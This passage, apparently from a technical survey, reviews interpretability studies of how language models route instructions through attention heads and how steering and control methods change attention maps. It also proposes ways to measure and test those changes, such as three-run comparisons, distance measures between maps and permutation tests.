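A model could interpret an instruction as soon as the instruction ends, or only when it produces the answer. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested this on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective. They took the residual stream vector at the instruction's last token, always a full stop or a colon, and called it an instruction vector. They then copied it onto a filler token in front of the adjective in a prompt with no instruction, and the right answer moved up in the model's ranking of next tokens.

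Copying the vectors from two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, copying layer 3 alone might raise the right answer's logit by 0.5 and copying layer 7 alone by 1.0, while copying both raises it by 3.0 (invented numbers). Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity. Their main measure, reciprocal rank, exaggerates it, because the measure rises by only 0.09 when the right answer moves from 100th place to 10th, but by 0.9 when it moves from 10th to first. But the pattern also appeared in the logits, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. Later tokens attend to this position in many layers, and a single copied layer probably supplies good content to only some of them. A test that patches one layer at a time can therefore miss a position that matters.

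In the 1-billion-parameter models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced paths from each prompt token to the answer. At every step they followed a head only to the token it attended to most, and they counted a path if it alone placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths started from the last instruction token than from any other, even though earlier tokens have more possible paths to the end. The one exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most of its paths started from the first full stop, where the main request is already complete. The tracing is weaker evidence than the copying because it involves no intervention and ignores every link except the strongest.

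This makes the full stop after "verse" in the running example a serious candidate for a relay. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text usually acts as an attention sink instead, so the full stop's role has to be tested separately in each model.

### Why the last prompt tokens need their own span

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that a different position was key, the last colon just before the answer. They gave Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) prompts containing question-and-answer examples, then copied the residual stream vector from one formatting token to the same token in a prompt without examples. Vectors from the last colon restored the task in most cases. Vectors from the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, restored almost nothing for most tasks.

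But once the model had seen one full example, a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. So a classifier that recognises "verse" at some position shows that the information is present there, but not that this information can make the model write verse.

The two findings are compatible. One study set its tasks with instructions and the other with examples, and a model may well store an instruction at the position where it ends, then copy it to the last position of the prompt when it has to answer. These two positions are far apart when the instruction comes at the start of the prompt and close together when it is a suffix. If a prompt with the suffix has no template tokens, both positions are the full stop after "verse".

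In a chat prompt, the template tokens separate the suffix from the answer, which is another reason to label them as a separate span. For every answer word after the first, heads can also read the last template token. The analyst should therefore block attention to "verse", to the full stop and to the template tokens separately, and report the first answer word apart from the rest. If blocking "verse" has no effect and blocking the full stop weakens the verse, heads are reading the instruction from the full stop, one token later. Treating the suffix as a single span would hide this shift.

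### Instruction tokens that gather the rest of the input

An instruction near the answer can also pass on content from the rest of the prompt. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, mainly Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. Each prompt contained a picture, a passage that supported a different answer, and an instruction to follow either the picture or the passage. The instruction was close to the answer, as a suffix is.

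They blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time. Blocking the answer's attention to the picture or passage made little difference, but blocking the instruction's attention to them pushed the model strongly towards the wrong source. In the deeper layers, blocking the answer's attention to the instruction also greatly reduced how often the model followed the instruction. Information from the picture or passage evidently reached the answer through the instruction.

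Zhang and colleagues then took prompts where the model had obeyed and decoded the vectors at the instruction tokens as if they came from the final layer. In early layers, the correct source's answer scored higher than the competing answer about half the time, which is chance. In deeper layers, it scored higher in over 95% of prompts.

Closeness to the answer can't explain the relay on its own. Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens that named the source with a second instruction nearby, "Answer the question with a single word." Blocking the flow of evidence into the tokens that named the source greatly reduced obedience, while blocking it into the formatting instruction had little effect. The result was the same when they swapped the order of the two instructions, and when they inserted a long, general system prompt before or between them.

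The check also limits what the finding implies for style. "Reply in verse." is more like the formatting instruction than an order to trust the passage over the picture. Its tokens may gather little information from the question, and the answer may draw on "time" directly. But the experiment measured only which source the model followed, so it doesn't show how the formatting instruction reached the answer.

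If a suffix gathers content, blocking attention to it will remove some of the question along with the instruction. The loss can be severe. In an image-captioning test, Zhang and colleagues blocked the instruction's attention to the picture in layers 14 to 16, and the METEOR score, which measures overlap with reference captions, fell from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the answer's attention to the picture left the score at 20.0. In the running example, the analyst should check that a drop in the verse score comes from losing the verse instruction and not from losing the topic. The analyst can do this by also blocking the neutral suffix, "Reply in words." If answers then stray from the topic of time, that suffix was carrying part of the question.

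### Heads that work against the instruction

Some heads carry the instruction to the answer, while others counteract it. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave small models prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the next word should be something like "bad". The label "Negative" comes after the input text, so it works much like a suffix. They scored each head by its effect on the logit difference, which is the opposite word's logit minus the original word's.

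In GPT-2, three heads illustrate the competition (layers and heads count from zero). The attention weights are from the last position of this prompt.

| Head | Token it attends to | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 5 | "Negative" | 0.57 | Favours "bad" |
| Layer 9, head 7 | "good" | 0.30 | Favours "bad" |
| Layer 10, head 1 | "good" | 0.54 | Favours "good" |

The first head brings the target label to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in layers 8 and 9 combine it with the content of "good". The last head preserves the original sentiment. The second and third attend to the same word and have opposite effects, like some of the heads in the names task. Pythia 410M and Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar competition, but in these models attention heads contributed more to changing the sentiment, and feed-forward blocks contributed less.

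When the prompt ended in "is not", the desired word became "good", and most of the heads' scores changed sign. The heads may still have behaved the same way, because a head that copies "good" scores negatively when the desired word is "bad" and positively when it is "good". Likewise, a head in the verse experiment could score negatively because it copies words from the question regardless of the instruction.

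Nguyen and colleagues next multiplied the value vector that the label-carrying head read from "Negative" or "Positive". GPT-2 had to rewrite whole sentences from film reviews to reverse their sentiment while changing little else. Without this edit, fewer than half of its rewrites changed the sentiment that a classifier assigned. With a large enough multiplier, over 90% did, and the number of word changes differed by less than 10% from the unedited model's.

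The multipliers went up to 1,024, far outside the model's normal range. As with strong steering, the gain is better evidence of this head's ability to control sentiment than of how much it contributes on its own. In the word-completion task, also reversing the preserving head added nothing to the gain from amplifying the label-carrying head. The edit flips the answer but leaves the head's attention map at that position unchanged.

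### Which layers to examine first

Most of this evidence points to the middle of the model. The function vectors for instructions worked best after 11 of 28 layers in one instruction-tuned Llama model and after 14 of 32 in the other. The label-carrying head in GPT-2 is in the eighth of 12 layers, and the caption test blocked the middle layers of a 28-layer model.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for instructions that govern a whole answer. They studied six, including writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title. For each instruction, they computed the average change it made to the residual stream of an instruction-tuned Llama model. They then gave the untuned base model the same prompt, replaced one head's output with the tuned model's, and measured how far the base model's state moved in the direction of that change. The heads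 with the largest effects were mostly in the middle layers, and in the tuned model they attended to the instruction far more than random heads did.

For the capitals instruction, removing a few of these heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring units in the early feed-forward blocks recovered much more, which suggests that those blocks prepare the content and the middle heads pass it on. If so, patching a middle head alone will understate its role.

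For verse, a sensible starting point is the heads in the middle half of the model, at the suffix's last tokens and the last template token. Attribution patching scores every layer at once, so this choice mainly affects slower tests such as path patching. The late layers are also worth checking, since heads there can promote or suppress particular words, as the preserving head in GPT-2 does. The most effective layer combinations in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' antonym task also varied with training. Most included one of the first two layers in the 1-billion-parameter base model and one of the last two in its instruction-tuned versions.

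### Different heads for different attributes

The heads that carry one instruction often have little effect on another. The top-ranked heads for Sun and colleagues' six instructions overlapped only partly. In the image experiments, mostly different heads promoted the passage and the picture, and blocking only the heads that promoted both had almost no effect. Blocking the 40 highest-ranked heads for following the passage, about 5% of the model's heads, made the model follow it about 60% less often. Blocking 30 such heads lowered the score on a general test of instruction following only slightly, from 66.4 to 65.3.

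Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared the heads on their high-ranking paths for different instructions. The heads in the first two layers looked nearly the same, while those in later layers differed. They conclude that a common mechanism processes the instruction and that the resulting vector then selects a circuit for the task.

A list of heads for verse therefore doesn't reliably identify the heads for formality or French, so the search has to be repeated for each attribute. Comparing the lists is still useful because a head that ranks highly for every attribute probably responds to instructions in general, and the neutral suffix can be used to test this.

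### How closely the experiments match a style suffix

None of these experiments places a style instruction after a question and follows it through a whole answer. The table shows how each one differs.

| Study | Position of the instruction | Output measured |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Before the question | First token of a short answer |
| Li and colleagues | Examples before the question | One or a few words |
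| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Before the question | One answer token |
| Zhang and colleagues | Near the answer, with an image and a passage | Mostly the first token; captions in one test |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Label after the input text | Next word; whole sentences in one test |
| Sun and colleagues | Part of the request | Internal state and whole answers |

The relay in the image experiments is the least certain to carry over. A model that handles images may depend more on text tokens to collect information from a picture, and a prompt like "What is time?" contains no competing sources. The contrastive sentiment prompts match the layout better, but the models are small. Their answers also repeat most of the input, which gives the preserving heads something to copy, whereas a poem about time repeats almost none of its prompt.

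The single-token results cover only the start of an answer, and the route can change after that. In Li and colleagues' longer tasks, a vector copied to the last prompt token often lost its effect after the first few words. When the model had to perform several different tasks in a row, the vector supported only the first, and information about the later ones appeared at the commas before each new item. These answers were word lists, which may be a poor model of a poem. If verse behaves similarly, the line breaks in the answer are the places to look for a renewed instruction, and a head that affects the first word may have no effect by the third line.

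## Comparing attention maps before and after control

The obvious way to see how control affects the heads that matter to an answer is to plot each head's attention map before and after control. An early example, from 2024, shows how many things besides the control itself can differ between the two maps.

### SelfControl and its attention pictures

Cai and colleagues call their method SelfControl. Its suffix score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a judging suffix, such as a question about whether the answer was helpful:

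suffix score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.06, the score is 0.25 (an illustrative case), even if some third token is more probable than either. The method then looks for an answer with a higher score:

1. Sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the prompt's stored keys and values, in every layer.
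3. Move the keys and values a step along the gradient, choosing a step size that raises the score.
4. Sample new answers from the edited prompt, and repeat.

In the paper's timing test, this took 54.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for an ordinary answer. On toxic prompts, it reduced the average toxicity score of Llama 2's answers from 0.440 to 0.285. On one toxicity test, however, random vectors matched or beat the gradient. Some changes under control, in attention as well as toxicity, may therefore have little to do with the direction of the edit.

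The paper's best-known figure uses an example from Avalon, a party game in which the player called Merlin has to hide his identity. The prompt tells the model that it is Merlin and asks it to speak. The judging suffix states that the reply must not contain the word "Merlin" and asks whether the reply followed this rule. Cai and colleagues plotted the attention from the "Yes" or "No" token in head 9 of layer 29. Before control, the reply contains "Merlin", the verdict is "No", and the token attends to that word in the reply. After control, the reply omits the name and the verdict is "Yes", but the token still attends to "Merlin" in the prompt and the suffix.

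The pictures suggest that this head picks out the names that bear on the verdict, which is roughly how Cai and colleagues read them. That is a reasonable hypothesis to test by patching, but the pictures can't show that control changed the head's behaviour. Attention to "Merlin" in the reply disappeared because the reply no longer contained the word, and a head that always attends to names would produce the same two pictures. The prompt printed for the controlled run also has an extra "please". The pictures show only one of 1,024 heads, and they show it while the model is judging the reply rather than writing it. They may also use the wrong row, because the model chose "No" at the colon after "Answer", one position before the "No" token.

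A second pair of pictures has the opposite fault. The prompt is about finding out that you are going to be a parent, and the suffix contains the question "Are you sad?" The text and the verdict are nearly the same in both pictures, but the one before control is captioned layer 3, head 3, and the one after is captioned layer 3, head 31. One of the captions may be a misprint. If both are correct, the pictures show two different heads, whose maps would differ even without control.

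Cai and colleagues also measured how much the edit lengthened the prompt's stored vectors in each layer. Edits against fear, disgust and leaking private data mostly affected the last layers, while edits for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness mostly affected early ones. This measure covers the whole model and doesn't depend on picking a head. But they set all decreases to zero for the plot, so a layer where control shortened the vectors looks unchanged. A layer where control changed only the vectors' direction also looks unchanged, because the measure only tracks length.

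### Three runs instead of two

The Merlin comparison mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new text. Teacher forcing can separate them, at the cost of one more run:

| Run | Control | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | Written freely |
| Forced | On | Copied from the baseline run |
| Free | On | Written freely |

The baseline and forced runs contain the same answer, so any difference between their maps comes from the intervention. The free run has the same intervention as the forced run but different text, so comparing those two shows the effect of the new text. Suppose a head's average suffix attention mass over the first 30 answer rows is 0.20 in the baseline run, 0.23 in the forced run and 0.40 in the free run. The intervention then accounts for 0.03 of the total rise, and the new text for 0.17. Someone who compared only the baseline and free runs would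 attribute the whole 0.20 rise to the intervention.

In the Avalon example, the forced run would keep the reply that names Merlin, insert the edited keys and values, and then append the judging suffix. If the head attended less to "Merlin" in that run, control would have caused the drop.

Forcing is unnecessary for the first word of the answer because the model has not written anything yet when it predicts that word. The forced and free runs are identical there and stay identical until the first token where the free answer differs from the baseline answer. The first row is therefore the easiest place to make a clean comparison, though it covers only the start of the answer.

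If control changes "Reply in prose." to "Reply in verse.", the model in the forced run reads an instruction to write verse followed by a prose answer. A head might respond to this mismatch, and the analyst might mistake the change in its attention for part of how the model normally follows the instruction. A fourth run can test for this by feeding the verse answer to the model with control off. Comparing it with the free run gives a second estimate of the intervention's effect, this time on verse. If the two estimates are close, the mismatch probably matters little. If they are far apart, the effect of control depends on the text, and the analyst should report both.

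A single run with control at zero strength is also a useful check, because the result should match the baseline run to within rounding error. If it doesn't, the difference comes from the software.

### Lining up the maps

The baseline and forced runs contain the same answer, so the analyst can compare their attention maps cell by cell if the suffixes are also the same length. A longer suffix would also change the distances between tokens, which affect some heads.

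The free run contains different words, so individual answer tokens have no counterparts in the other runs, and the analyst has to add up the weights on each labelled span instead. The answer span grows with every row, so the analyst should compare row 5 of one answer with row 5 of the other, and average only over rows that both answers have.

A learned prefix adds columns that don't exist in the baseline run. The simplest solution is to give the prefix its own span, with a mass of zero in the baseline. That counts all attention to the prefix as change, which is correct but not very informative, because some attention has to go there. It also helps to leave out the prefix and rescale the other spans to add up to 1, which shows whether control changed how the head divides its attention among the original tokens.

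The effect on attention maps also depends on where control enters the model. Adding a vector to a head's values cannot change that head's own map, but adding one to its queries or keys usually does. Adding a constant to the attention scores changes the map by design. SelfControl edits keys as well as values, so some change in the maps is inevitable. Later heads are more interesting because the intervention reaches them only through the residual stream.

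### Measuring how far a map has moved

Let p be a row of the map before control and q the same row afterwards, either over tokens or over spans. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of attention that has moved. As an illustration, suppose the masses on the first token, the question and the suffix go from (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). The absolute differences are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, and the total variation is half their sum, 0.20, which means a fifth of the head's attention has moved from the first token to the suffix.

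Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each row with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j ln(q_j / m_j)

In the example, m is (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). The first sum is about 0.027 and the second about 0.024, so the divergence is about 0.025 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its maximum possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Divergence and total variation usually rank heads in a similar order, but they treat small weights differently. If a head moves 0.05 of its attention to a token that had none, as in (1.00, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), the divergence is about 0.018. If it goes from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.45, 0.55), the divergence is about 0.001. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases. Divergence is therefore better for finding heads that have begun attending to new tokens. Total variation is easier to explain, which is probably reason enough to prefer it for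 most purposes.

The change in entropy shows whether attention has become more concentrated or more spread out:

ΔH = −Σ_j q_j ln q_j + Σ_j p_j ln p_j

Entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.94 nats in the example because the head now divides its attention more evenly. But entropy does not depend on which token gets which weight, so a change from (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.10, 0.70) moves half of the head's attention without changing the entropy.

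Loss of mass on key tokens is the most specific of the four. The analyst picks a set of tokens K that the model needs for the task, and computes

ΔM = Σ_j∈K q_j − Σ_j∈K p_j

A negative value means that attention to those tokens has fallen. The result depends heavily on the choice of K. In the example, ΔM is zero if K is the question and −0.20 if K is the first token. But the first token is usually an attention sink, so the drop only means that the head has become less idle.

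Leaving out the first token helps to separate these cases. The remaining shares go from (0.33, 0.67) to (0.20, 0.80), a total variation of 0.13. After control, the head attends more to tokens other than the first, and a somewhat larger share of that attention goes to the suffix.

Summing attention weights within a span can hide shifts between its tokens, though any change in the sum reflects a real change in the weights. For example, a shift from "verse" to the full stop leaves the suffix's total unchanged, although the two tokens may play quite different roles. The baseline and forced runs can also be compared token by token, with no extra runs.

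The distance between maps should be computed for each question and then averaged, because opposite changes can cancel in an average map. If control raises a head's suffix mass by 0.20 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.20 on the other half, the average map shows no change. The signed change in suffix mass should be reported with the distance, which doesn't show whether the mass rose or fell.

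### How much change is ordinary

Distances between attention maps are never negative, so even an irrelevant change of wording produces a positive average. The analyst can estimate this noise floor with paraphrases. "Answer in verse." and "Write in verse." mean the same as "Reply in verse.", and many tokenizers split all three into the same number of tokens. The analyst feeds the model the same answer after each version and measures how far each head's map moves. Suppose, for illustration, that changing "verse" to "prose" moves head A's map by 0.20 and head B's by 0.12, while paraphrasing moves them by 0.04 and 0.11. Head B is sensitive to wording in general, while head A responds much more to the change from verse to prose than to a paraphrase.

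A steering vector needs another baseline, because paraphrases don't measure the effect of pushing the model's internal state off its usual course. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same place, provide one. Random vectors did well enough on SelfControl's toxicity test that a steering study without them is hard to interpret.

If the model samples its words, two uncontrolled answers to the same prompt will also have different attention maps. The distance between those maps is the right noise floor for comparing the baseline and free runs.

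The number of heads creates a further problem. With 1,024 heads and a 5% significance threshold, about 51 heads would pass by chance even if control did nothing. Dividing the threshold by the number of heads gives 0.00005, which is safe but strict. It is also awkward for tests based on random shuffles, because reaching so small a value takes more than 20,000 of them. A better option here uses the largest value across all heads:

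1. For each question and head, subtract the paraphrase distance from the control distance.
2. Pick a random half of the questions and flip the sign of their differences, using the same flips for every head. This amounts to swapping the labels "control" and "paraphrase".
3. Average the differences for each head and write down the largest average among the 1,024.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.
5. Keep the heads whose real average exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

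The chance of keeping even one false head is then about 5%. Every head gets the same flips, so the test accounts for heads that change together. The unit has to be the question, not the row, because rows from the same answer resemble each other. Counting 30 such rows as independent observations would make many chance differences look significant. An analyst who wants a longer list of heads for later patching, and can tolerate some false ones, could limit the expected share of false heads instead of the chance of keeping any.

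Few published comparisons include all of this. Three from 2026 are still informative, mainly because they introduced control into the model in different ways and found different changes in the attention maps.

### Steering that moves attention off important tokens

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors that act on queries. The method adds λr to a head's query, where r is the vector and λ its strength. The attention score of each token j then changes by

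λ (r · k_j) / √d

Only differences between tokens in how much their attention scores change affect the weights, because the softmax cancels any change that is equal for every token. If two tokens have keys k_a and k_b, steering multiplies the ratio of their weights by exp(λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d). In the head where it is applied, this kind of steering acts only by moving attention, so that head's map captures the whole immediate effect. When steering is applied to the residual stream, the map may miss part of the effect, because queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks all change together.

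To see which tokens lose attention, Luo and colleagues defined a head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that receives at least 80% of the head's attention without steering. This set had fewer than 30 tokens in texts of about 250. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with a power-seeking vector and computed ΔM for every head at every step of the answer. The vector pushes answers towards expressing a desire for influence and control. The table shows how often the focus set lost at least a given amount of attention. "Projected" is their corrected version of the vector.

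| Attention lost | Ordinary tasks, plain | Ordinary tasks, projected | Power-seeking prompts, plain | Power-seeking prompts, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 31% | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.15 or more | 22% | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| 0.25 or more | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

The correction, a key-orthogonal projection, starts from 4,000 ordinary prompts covering mathematics, instructions, physical common sense and reading comprehension. For each head, Luo and colleagues took the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of all other tokens, found the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, and removed those directions from the steering vector. The corrected vector can still shift attention within each group of tokens but can do little to shift it between them. They applied the correction only to the 20% of heads where the original vector posed the greatest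 risk. The measurements on ordinary tasks used the same set of prompts that supplied the directions, so the power-seeking prompts are the fairer test, and the improvement on them is smaller but still large.

The steered model's mistakes fit the idea of lost attention. One problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15 and asks for the total with a tip. The model with plain steering replied that the cost of the pizza was not given. On 100 such arithmetic problems, at a somewhat higher strength, the results were:

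| | Accuracy | Wrongly claimed missing information | Power-seeking score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Plain steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| Projected steering | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

The projection also shortens the vector, and the weaker push alone could produce the same pattern. Luo and colleagues tested this by shortening the original vectors in the same heads by the same amount, keeping their direction. With a vector for truthfulness, the two versions steered about equally well (64.5 for shortened, 64.1 for projected). But average accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with the projected ones, so the vector's direction mattered much more than its length.

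They also tried a blunter correction, removing the main directions of variation among all keys to keep the whole attention map from changing. This protected the model's other abilities but eliminated most of the steering, as expected, since the steering method can act only through the map.

The test most relevant to a style suffix used a formatting vector, derived from the difference between prompts with and without an instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the plain vector produced fully quoted answers 88.5% of the time and the projected one 84.6%. At 16,000 tokens, the rates fell to 36.4% and 71.6%. The model also had to find a fact hidden in the long text, which it did 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with the plain vector and 88.2% with the projected one.

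The main weakness is the definition of the focus set. Many heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, so their focus set is just the attention sink unless the analyst leaves that token out. When one of these heads loses focus, a previously idle head has started attending to other tokens. That might also do harm, but it is different from a head that stops attending to the price of a pizza. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show how much of the 31% comes from each kind of loss.

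### A vector that shifts attention when the written instruction does not

Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, compared several kinds of control in models that take sound and text. They made a steering vector by giving the model the same recording with two instructions, one to focus on the meaningful part of the audio and one to focus on the entire audio, and subtracting one internal state from the other. They added this vector to the residual stream in every layer while the model answered, and rescaled the result to keep its original length.

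One study measured the share of attention Qwen2-Audio places on audio tokens in each layer, averaged over heads, under four conditions: no control, a written instruction to focus, a vector made by contrasting the recording with silence, and a vector made from two instructions. Only the last clearly raised the share, mostly in the later layers.

So a vector built from written instructions moved attention in a way that a written instruction did not. Likewise, a steering vector for verse might change the attention maps considerably while the suffix "Reply in verse." changes them very little. The steered maps would then be poor evidence of how the model follows the suffix.

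The comparison between the two vectors is less secure. Both were multiplied by 0.1, but this makes them equally strong only if they are the same length, so the silence vector may have been weaker. Random vectors of matched length would have helped. Averaging over heads could also hide a few heads that did respond to the written instruction.

Lin and Lee then checked whether the shift in attention meant anything, which few studies of attention maps do. They built 500 recordings, each with three sounds of about five seconds, such as a cat, a frog and someone speaking French, with a second of noise between them. For each sound they made a vector by contrasting a question about where that sound occurs with an instruction to analyse everything. They ran the model on the same prompt with and without the vector, slid a window along the recording, and computed

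ratio = window's share of audio attention with steering / window's share without steering

The estimated location of the sound was the window with the highest ratio, averaged over the later half of the layers. Dividing by the unsteered share cancels any existing bias toward one part of the recording, much as the baseline run does in the three-run procedure.

The table shows how much of the true interval the guessed window covered, compared with asking the model for the start time in words.

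| | Beginning | Middle | End | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random window | 20.8% | 41.6% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, asked | 36.9% | 53.0% | 5.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, attention shift | 36.9% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, asked | 98.9% | 33.5% | 7.9% | 46.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, attention shift | 74.0% | 48.3% | 83.9% | 68.7% |

When asked where a sound was, Audio Flamingo 3 nearly always placed it at the beginning. The shift in attention was far more accurate overall, so it carries information about where the sound is. Its accuracy varied by position, though, and for sounds in the middle it was only about seven points above chance in Audio Flamingo 3. Lin and Lee describe the middle as the weakest position in both models, but in Qwen2-Audio the weakest was the beginning.

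The sharpest increases in attention also went to the later sounds. When Lin and Lee steered towards the first sound, attention to it rose only modestly, but it avoided the large drop that occurred when they steered towards one of the others. A plot of increases alone would have missed most of this effect. For the same reason, an analyst comparing the verse and prose runs should look for spans where attention holds steady under one suffix but drops under the other.

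### A robot model whose behaviour changes while its maps barely do

The third comparison points the other way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, worked with models that turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. They noticed that the internal state behind the movement depends less and less on the target object in the last layers. Their remedy carries information forward from earlier layers. In the last third of the layers, they replace what each layer adds to the residual stream, Δh_k, with a running average:

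m_k = β m_k−1 + (1 − β) Δh_k

The factor β depends on the robot's recent movement and is larger when the robot moves steadily in one direction. The method does not edit any attention maps.

Zhao and colleagues measured what they call object awareness by painting over the target object with the image's average colour and recording how much the model's internal state changed, relative to the state's length. In the final layer of the model π0.5, object awareness rose from 0.056 without the method to 0.087 with it. Painting over a similar-sized patch of background, or the same number of scattered pixels, had a smaller effect. Covering the target changed the state 1.8 times as much as the stronger control without the method, and 2.0 times as much with it, so greater sensitivity to damaged images does not fully explain the rise.

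Zhao and colleagues plotted the attention from the movement tokens to the image in layers 13, 16 and 18, with and without the method. For the same inputs, the maps looked almost unchanged. They also plotted the share of this attention that fell on the target object in every layer, and the curves with and without the method were close together. Someone looking only at the maps would conclude that the method did very little.

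The control method had a real but modest effect on behaviour. Across five sets of simulated household tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with changed goals or target objects, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly on three of the other sets. On a real robot that had to put a pear in a bowl, successes rose from 17 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be chance. A rival method, which uses attention maps to discard distracting parts of the image, lowered π0.5's average slightly, to 47.7%.

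The similarity of the maps is also less surprising because, in the simulated tasks, the method edited only the last six layers of π0.5, starting with layer 13. A layer computes its attention before it adds anything to the residual stream, so within a single pass the map in layer 13 cannot reflect the edit, and those in the next few layers reflect only part of it. Zhao and colleagues also judged the maps by eye and by the total attention on the target object, which would miss shifts elsewhere in the image or opposite changes in different heads. A stricter test would be to measure the total variation between each head's maps before and after control, and compare it with the variation caused by slightly altering the images.

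Even so, the internal state and the movements changed while attention to the target object hardly did. This is consistent with a gradient measurement by Zhao and colleagues, who computed how strongly each pixel influenced the chosen movement. The target object's share of this influence rose in all five sets of tasks, including the three where the robot succeeded slightly less often.

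## Testing whether a change in attention causes the change in the answer

Suppose control turns the answer into verse and also changes a head's attention map much more than a paraphrase does. The shift in attention may have caused the verse, or the head may have caused it by copying different content from the same tokens, with the new map only a side effect. Patching the head's whole output can't distinguish these explanations. To distinguish them, the analyst can swap attention weights and values separately between the runs with and without control, or change the attention directly, with no other control, and see whether the answer changes.

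### Splitting a change into weights and values

Let a be the head's attention to the suffix, and p the projection of the suffix's vector onto the verse-minus-prose direction, per unit of attention. The suffix's direct effect is a × p. Suppose, for illustration, that control raises a from 0.20 to 0.40 and p from 3.0 to 3.5. The effect then rises from 0.60 to 1.40, and the increase of 0.80 splits as follows:

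Δ(ap) = Δa × p + a × Δp + Δa × Δp

0.80 = 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10

The 0.60 comes from applying more weight to the old content, and the next 0.10 comes from applying the old weight to the new content. The last 0.10 arises only when both change, so it can't be assigned to either change alone.

Because of this product term, the measured effect of swapping the weights depends on the direction of the swap. Putting the controlled run's weights into the baseline run raises the effect from 0.60 to 1.20, a gain of 0.60. Putting the baseline weights into the controlled run lowers it from 1.40 to 0.70, a loss of 0.70. It is best to report both. The Shapley rule averages them, which attributes 0.65 of the total 0.80 change to the weights and the remaining 0.15 to the values.

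Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the extra 0.20 of attention must also be subtracted from other tokens. If it came from the first token, whose value vector is usually tiny, the weight part stays near 0.60. If it came from question tokens with a projection of 1.0, the head loses 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.20, and the weight part falls to 0.40. The full calculation therefore sums ΔA[t,j] × p_j over every token in the row.

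The analysis so far covers one head's direct effect. To measure the effect on the answer, the analyst feeds both runs the same fixed text, replaces the attention weights in one run with the stored weights from the other, and recomputes everything that follows. A second experiment replaces the values instead of the weights. Freezing means holding either the weights or the values at their levels from the run without control.

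Another useful test is to freeze the attention weights and values together. A steering vector added to the residual stream at an answer position can affect the logits directly or through the feed-forward blocks, without passing through any attention head. If most of the effect remains under this freeze, attention contributed little to it.

### Why a shift in the keys can cancel out

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) shows how adding steering vectors to a head's queries, keys or values affects its attention weights and output. Adding the same vector to every key changes neither.

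To see why, write the attention score of token j as s_j = q · k_j / √d. Adding a vector u to every key changes the score to

s_j + q · u / √d

The extra term doesn't depend on j, so every token in the row gets the same bonus, c. The softmax then cancels it:

e^(s_j + c) / Σ_i e^(s_i + c) = e^(s_j) / Σ_i e^(s_i)

Query steering, which Luo and colleagues used, changes each token's score by a different amount. In the earlier example head, the scores were 4 for the first token, 2 for "verse" and 1 for "time", with weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the new query lowers the first score by 1, raises the second by 1 and leaves the third unchanged, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

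Adding a vector w to every value moves the head's mixture of values by exactly w, whatever the attention map looks like, because the weights add up to 1. Query steering, by contrast, affects the head's output only by changing the map. The analyst can use this difference as a quick test of the code. Freezing the map of a steered head should cancel query steering in that head completely and leave value steering untouched.

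The cancellation for keys fails when only some positions get the vector. This can easily happen because the software stores the prompt's keys before the answer begins. If steering starts with the first word of the answer, only the new keys contain u. Suppose half of a head's attention is on the answer so far and 0.20 is on the suffix. Adding 1 to the answer tokens' attention scores lowers the suffix's share to 0.20 / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5) = 0.11, even though the suffix's keys are unchanged.

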